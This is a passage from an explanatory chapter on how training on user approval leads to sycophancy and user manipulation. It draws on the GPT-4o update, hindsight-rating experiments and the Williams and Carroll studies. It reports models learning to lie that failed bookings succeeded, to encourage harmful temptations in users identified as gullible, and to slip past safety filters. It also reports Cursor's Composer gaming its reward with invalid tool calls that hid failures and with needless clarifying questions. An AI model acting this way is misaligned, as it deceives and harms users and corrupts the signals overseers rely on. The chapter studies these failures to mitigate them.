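where $p$ is the reference model's probability of agreeing, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and other replies, and $Z$ is the average over all its replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

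The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when a model rarely agrees with a mistake, so training raises that rate little in absolute terms. If the reference model praised the budget only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise this to 0.7%.

The exponentials give extra weight to unusually high rewards, so stronger optimisation can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.7, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0.6 and the tenth, which is very flattering, gets 1. Agreement has the lower average reward. If its probability starts at 20%, it falls to 19% with $\beta = 1$ but rises to 37% with $\beta = 0.1$, because the policy moves towards the rare reply with the highest reward. A company that checked for sycophancy after weak optimisation could wrongly conclude that stronger optimisation would be safe.

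Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect, but it depends only on the order of the scores. If the praise always scores even slightly higher than the correction, a system that generates four candidates will send the praise whenever at least one candidate contains it, which is 59% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on their factual questions. As $N$ grew, best-of-N sampling made the chosen replies more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The language model was more sycophantic overall after online reinforcement learning than before it.

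Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give the strongest reason to doubt that this step explains most sycophancy in practice. They tested three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training: pre-training on general text, then training to imitate example answers, then training on preferences between pairs of replies. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent after each stage.

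| Model | Gives up a right answer when the user objects | Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Validates the user when giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were already about as sycophantic before it began. One of the largest later increases came from a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, which involved no approval. That stage raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

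The findings are consistent with the formula, which predicts a large change only if the reward clearly favours agreement. They suggest that the reward didn't clearly favour agreement in these pipelines, although the preferred replies in the training pairs expressed slightly more sycophancy than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. None of the pairs were thumbs ratings from a deployed product. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy may have come from approval indirectly. The models they studied are small, and larger ones may behave differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a contrary analysis of 17 models, which found that this kind of later training amplifies sycophancy.

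Training on approval is riskier when the model already praises flawed work often. If a model has learned from examples to praise half of all flawed budgets, later training with the same advantage of 0.2 and $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise that share to 88%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies normally reward accuracy, safety and adherence to written guidelines as well as approval, and these other rewards can outweigh users' taste for flattery. The clearest public case in which they didn't is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

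OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI tried to limit the damage on Sunday night by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

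During training, the model wrote new replies to prompts, and OpenAI scored them with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI didn't explain how it turned past ratings into scores for new replies. Because this was online reinforcement learning, the episode provides little evidence about methods that imitate or reweight logged replies.

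The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not blame the thumbs signal alone. It wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

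The food-truck example shows how adding a reward signal can weaken the effect of an existing one. Suppose a primary reward scores the correction 0.3 higher than the praise, while the thumbs reward scores the praise 0.2 higher. As before, the model initially praises the budget 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on the primary reward alone lowers this rate to 1%. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, the rate falls only to 5%, though training still reduces flattery. If thumbs make up 70%, the rate rises to 29%.

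How well the safeguard works also depends on the question. If the woman asks whether she was right to quarrel with her business partner, a reward for accuracy may score both possible answers equally. Even a 30% weight on thumbs ratings would then raise the probability of the flattering answer from 20% to 31%. A company's chatbot could therefore become more accurate on factual tests but more sycophantic about people's private lives.

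OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because its measures of success included thumbs ratings, which were also a reward in training.

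Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate people. They also report that OpenAI's teams later concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account attributes the problem to user approval more directly than OpenAI's published account does.

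The article reports that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about HH's flattery as soon as HH was public, so people don't approve of agreement without limit. It also reports that the version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as new in the April update, so that reward probably can't explain the earlier version's behaviour.

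### Asking for ratings after the consequences

If people overrate a reply because they can't foresee its results, a company could ask them to rate it later. The food-truck owner might approve of the praise today but give it a thumbs-down when she gets her first insurance bill.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a version that doesn't require waiting, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model plays a shopper who questions a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. With ordinary feedback, the shopper rates the chatbot immediately. With hindsight simulation, the shopper first learns whether the purchase met their needs. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by overselling it.

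A small Llama model trained on immediate ratings learned to tell shoppers that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Both satisfaction and value rose when the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with two chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements they had received. A purchase had a value of −1 if it failed to meet the requirements and up to 1 if it met them, with 1 for the lowest price. Not buying had a value of 0.

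| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good. The participants' ratings are direct evidence that approval can fail to distinguish a helpful chatbot from a deceptive one. This evidence has limits, because a language model supplied all the feedback used in training, and participants were choosing products for an imaginary shopper with one clear requirement. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. Training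 on hindsight ratings therefore greatly reduced false claims about products but changed sycophancy only a little.

A company could try the same idea by sending users a question a week later and attaching their answers to the logged conversations. Few would reply, and many outcomes take longer than a week. Waiting also fails when the user never discovers the mistake. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise may lose a friend and still believe that the friend was at fault. Claude's users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, and most of those who acted on such beliefs kept believing them.

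### Limiting what approval can do

The simplest remedy is to give approval a small weight, but the quarrel example shows that even a small weight can determine which response is favored when the other rewards don't distinguish between them. Nie and colleagues went further by using predicted approval only to help select training examples, which reduces the opportunity for reward hacking such as the needless "bye".

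Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint on sycophancy itself: when a user states a false belief, training mustn't make agreement more likely than it was in the reference model. They prove that the smallest change to the trained policy that achieves this is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

For the food-truck budget, $\lambda$ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which cancels the advantage of praise and returns the probability of praise to 20%. The rest of the reward still applies, so the chatbot can learn to phrase its corrections in ways that people like.

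To use the penalty, a company needs to know both that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it. Penalising agreement everywhere would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. A program that detects agreement will also make mistakes, and training may favour the endorsements it misses. For example, the chatbot might stop saying "great plan" and simply help the woman order the truck. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

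The constraint also does not reduce the reference model's own sycophancy. If Yang and colleagues are right that most of it is present before preference training, a company trying to reduce it would have to start with the example answers used earlier in training. In their three models, the training sets that expressed sycophancy most strongly all consisted of such examples, and the sets written around invented personalities tended to score highest.

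### Testing for sycophancy before release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes a plan to let more users try models and give feedback before release, which would help only if the company asked them something other than whether they liked the replies.

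A single test isn't enough, because different kinds of sycophancy can change in opposite directions. Between pre-training and the end of preference training, SmolLM3 became less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but more likely to share the user's opinions and validate them. Testing only factual questions would have shown an improvement. Tests also need to cover personal advice, which has no answer key. Cheng and colleagues used disputes that Reddit users had already judged, and found that 11 leading models sided with the person judged to be in the wrong 51% of the time. The Reddit verdicts reflect the norms of one online community, though judgements from crowdworkers gave similar results.

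Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will fix the problem without outside pressure, because flattery brings users back. They recommend that regulators require such audits before release. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer for people in distress. Some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and had linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

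## Influencing users to obtain better feedback

A sycophantic chatbot gives people replies they already like, but a chatbot can also get better ratings by changing what its users want. Suppose a man learning the piano asks a chatbot to message him every evening and keep him to an hour's practice. One evening he is tired and would like to hear that ten minutes is enough. Telling him so would be sycophantic. If the chatbot instead persuades him over several weeks that an hour a day was a silly ambition, his ratings will rise because his aims have changed.

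Influencing what a user believes, wants or does isn't always bad. People go to teachers and therapists partly because they want to change. But training may favour whatever influence improves the feedback, whether or not it leaves the user better off.

### How far ahead the reward looks

Suppose the man gives a thumbs-up to 50% of messages that urge him to do the full hour and 30% of messages that tell him to relax. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one relaxed message changes his mind, and that he then likes 80% of them. A one-step objective counts only the reaction to each message, so it favours urging him to do the full hour. An objective that adds up the expected rewards over $n$ messages gives a total of $0.5n$ for urging him and $0.3 + 0.8(n-1)$ for telling him to relax, and the second total is higher from $n = 2$. The value-based methods of an earlier chapter estimate such totals,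 so they can credit the first relaxed message with the ratings that come after it.

A one-step objective can also reward influence, but less directly. A reply, such as a reassuring lie, can change a user's mind before they rate it. Later logs also include users whose minds have already changed. If these users like only 20% of the reminders, relaxed messages get a higher average rating than reminders once more than a quarter of users have changed their minds.

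Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general theory. They write the user's state of mind at time $t$ as $\theta_t$, and let the system's actions affect it. A system that maximises ratings as they come in then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0;\theta_0) + r(s_1,a_1;\theta_1) + \dots + r(s_{H-1},a_{H-1};\theta_{H-1})\big],$$

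where each reward depends on the user's state of mind at that step, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps that count. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, for a reward of −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Doing nothing earns less than this over three steps or more, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for any case with two possible states of mind and no way back. If the user's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

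A longer horizon can also reduce the incentive to influence users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that optimises only for the next step will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. The piano student might find after ten messages that he can't play the piece he had promised for his sister's birthday, and never give another thumbs-up. The relaxed messages would then have earned 7.5 in total, and the reminders would overtake them after the fifteenth message. Changing his mind would therefore give the system a higher total over a horizon of five messages, but not over 20.

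The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, described in the previous chapter, shows how poorly an immediate rating can reflect the outcome. Participants' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their purchases when the chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings, but they did when it had been trained on ratings given after the outcome.

A later rating doesn't help if the user's aims have changed, though. If the piano student now believes he never cared much about the piano, he won't regret anything, and his rating a year later will be as favourable as one on the day.

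Someone has to decide which version of the user should judge the replies. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice and find a flaw in each.

| Whose preferences judge the replies | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at the time of each reply | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more freely |
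| The user's at the start | Holds people to old preferences, and can still favour influence |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that path |
| The user's at the time, with no change to how preferences develop | May leave the system little to do |
| The user's at the time, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
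| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences the user might have, with none worse served than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

They suggest that ordinary training on human feedback resembles the second row, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

### One pass or many rounds

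Training once on a fixed log usually increases influence on users only a little. Suppose 0.1% of the old chatbot's messages use a tactic that earns a thumbs-up 90% of the time, compared with 50% for other messages. Filtered imitation, which copies only the liked replies, multiplies the odds of the tactic by 1.8, so the new chatbot uses it in 0.18% of messages. If the company repeatedly releases the latest chatbot, records a new log and trains again, the share reaches 26% after ten rounds and 87% after 15.

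Repeated rounds also produce new tactics. Each new chatbot writes variations on whatever earned its predecessor good ratings, and users' reactions determine which variations the next chatbot learns. After enough rounds, the log can contain replies that the first chatbot would almost never have written.

Methods that estimate Q-values are a partial exception, because they can combine pieces of different records. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed this with a two-player cooking game. In some logged games, a player put a plate down on the counter. In others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. From these, the program could learn that leaving a plate beside its partner would get the partner to serve the soup, although nobody in the log had done this on purpose. A program can therefore learn to influence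 someone without a successful example in its log. However, the influence in this study was meant to help the pair score more points, and a game with six possible moves is much simpler than a conversation.

### The experiments of Williams, Carroll and colleagues

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest test of repeated training on user feedback. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test situations. Another model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. Language models played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

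In each round, the current model held new conversations. Each conversation's score was the average rating of its turns, so an early reply could get credit for a later reaction. To simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the program labelled replies in the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good and those in the bottom sixteenth as bad. It then trained the model on these labels with KTO, which doesn't require good and bad replies to be paired.

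| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user describes a harmful temptation and wants approval | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice about an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
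| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and politics settings, the model came closer to pleasing users to an extreme than to influencing them, since those users had already shown what they wanted to hear. In the booking setting, it changed what users believed, and in the advice setting it changed what they did. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to someone's values, which their experiments didn't test for.

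The experiments also provide little evidence about long horizons. The conversations had one or two turns, and the harm came from repeated rounds of training with this short horizon. In trials with up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. These users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This follows from the objective, because the profile is part of the model's input and treating the two groups differently earns the highest total reward.

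The model could identify susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were susceptible and the only clue was their favourite colour, which the model learned to use. In another, all users opened with the same kinds of message, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

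### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem, and they showed no change for the model trained with 2% susceptible users.

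They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped inventing bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

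A filter in effect becomes part of the reward, so repeated training teaches the model to exploit whatever the filter misses. Filters can still help, but a company that adds one and sees the old fault disappear needs to check for new faults.

### Simulated users and real ones

A fair objection is that the researchers built the weakness into the users. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and so rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They add that repeatedly releasing these models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also rely on their finding that the behaviour can emerge even when only 2% of users reward harmful replies.

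This answers only the part of the objection about how many people are susceptible. The simulated 2% were also easy to recognise and rated everything, whereas real users rate rarely and erratically. It is much safer to assume that some real people approve of replies that harm them, given the thumbs data from Claude's users in the previous chapter.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that the training caused them.

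Later studies with newer models found similar but smaller effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience had preferred. Harmful content increased in nine comparisons out of ten, but mostly from a low base. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Small changes are to be expected from a single round of training. The training also made Llama's sales pitches slightly more appealing to real people, who chose them over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

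*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) likewise describes several kinds of deception that emerge in small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models when evaluators judge mainly the final result.

The strongest evidence from real people concerns persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants said how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and then answered again. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 logged conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

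With open Llama models, using the reward model moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average. The smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is filtered imitation, made no significant difference. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the reward model added only about 0.6 points. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions remained.

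One fixed log was therefore enough to learn how to change real people's minds. But the reward was the change of opinion, so the study shows only that persuasion can be learned when it is rewarded directly, not that a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would become more persuasive.

### Retraining every few hours on live users

Some companies now repeat the cycle of release and retraining several times a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model should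 make one only when $p$ is above 25%.

Their training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so they release each new version and collect users' reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit to programmers was fewer interruptions.

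Cursor's Composer is an agent that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands through "tool calls", and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure didn't count. This gave the policy some control over which of its failures were missing from the training data (see the chapter on missing ratings). Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions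 instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Both tactics exploited the way Cursor calculated the reward, and neither changed what programmers wanted, but they show that rapid retraining on live users can produce tactics nobody planned. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with than in simulation, because people with work to do will complain. That is a good argument for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it is weaker for advice. A user who has come to want what the chatbot offers won't complain, and the company's metrics will improve.

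### What a log would have to record

By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences users if their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed with a system that does nothing. An ordinary chat log can't be used to make that comparison. The piano student's logged ratings would rise whether the chatbot had influenced the student's preferences or become a better coach.

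The company would first need to know what the user wanted and believed before the conversations, right after them and some time later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with opinions. He could state his goal when he signs up and report his practice a month later. Someone other than the chatbot should ask him, since the chatbot could influence his answers.

Many beginners give up the piano anyway, so the company also needs a comparison group. It could randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot, or to no chatbot for a while, and record which version wrote each reply. When the model is retrained every few hours, the company needs that record to tell when a tactic first appeared.

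It would also have to record what really happened. In the booking setting, only the tool's error message shows whether the booking succeeded or the chatbot lied about it, because the user's messages and rating look the same either way.

Averages could still hide the problem. If the chatbot persuaded 2% of its users to practise half an hour less each day, the average for all users would fall by only 0.6 minutes. To find those users, the company would have to keep the information the model had about each person, including stored profiles, and compare how the chatbot treated different groups.

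Even a proven change of mind may result from good arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour separately from manipulative cues in the model's replies, using experiments with people in Britain, the United States and India. A company could label its logged replies for such cues, though a labelling model might miss subtle steering, as the booking filter did.

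Such a log would be far more intrusive than a record of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company could also use it to train a more persuasive chatbot, since Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model from conversations with measured changes of opinion.
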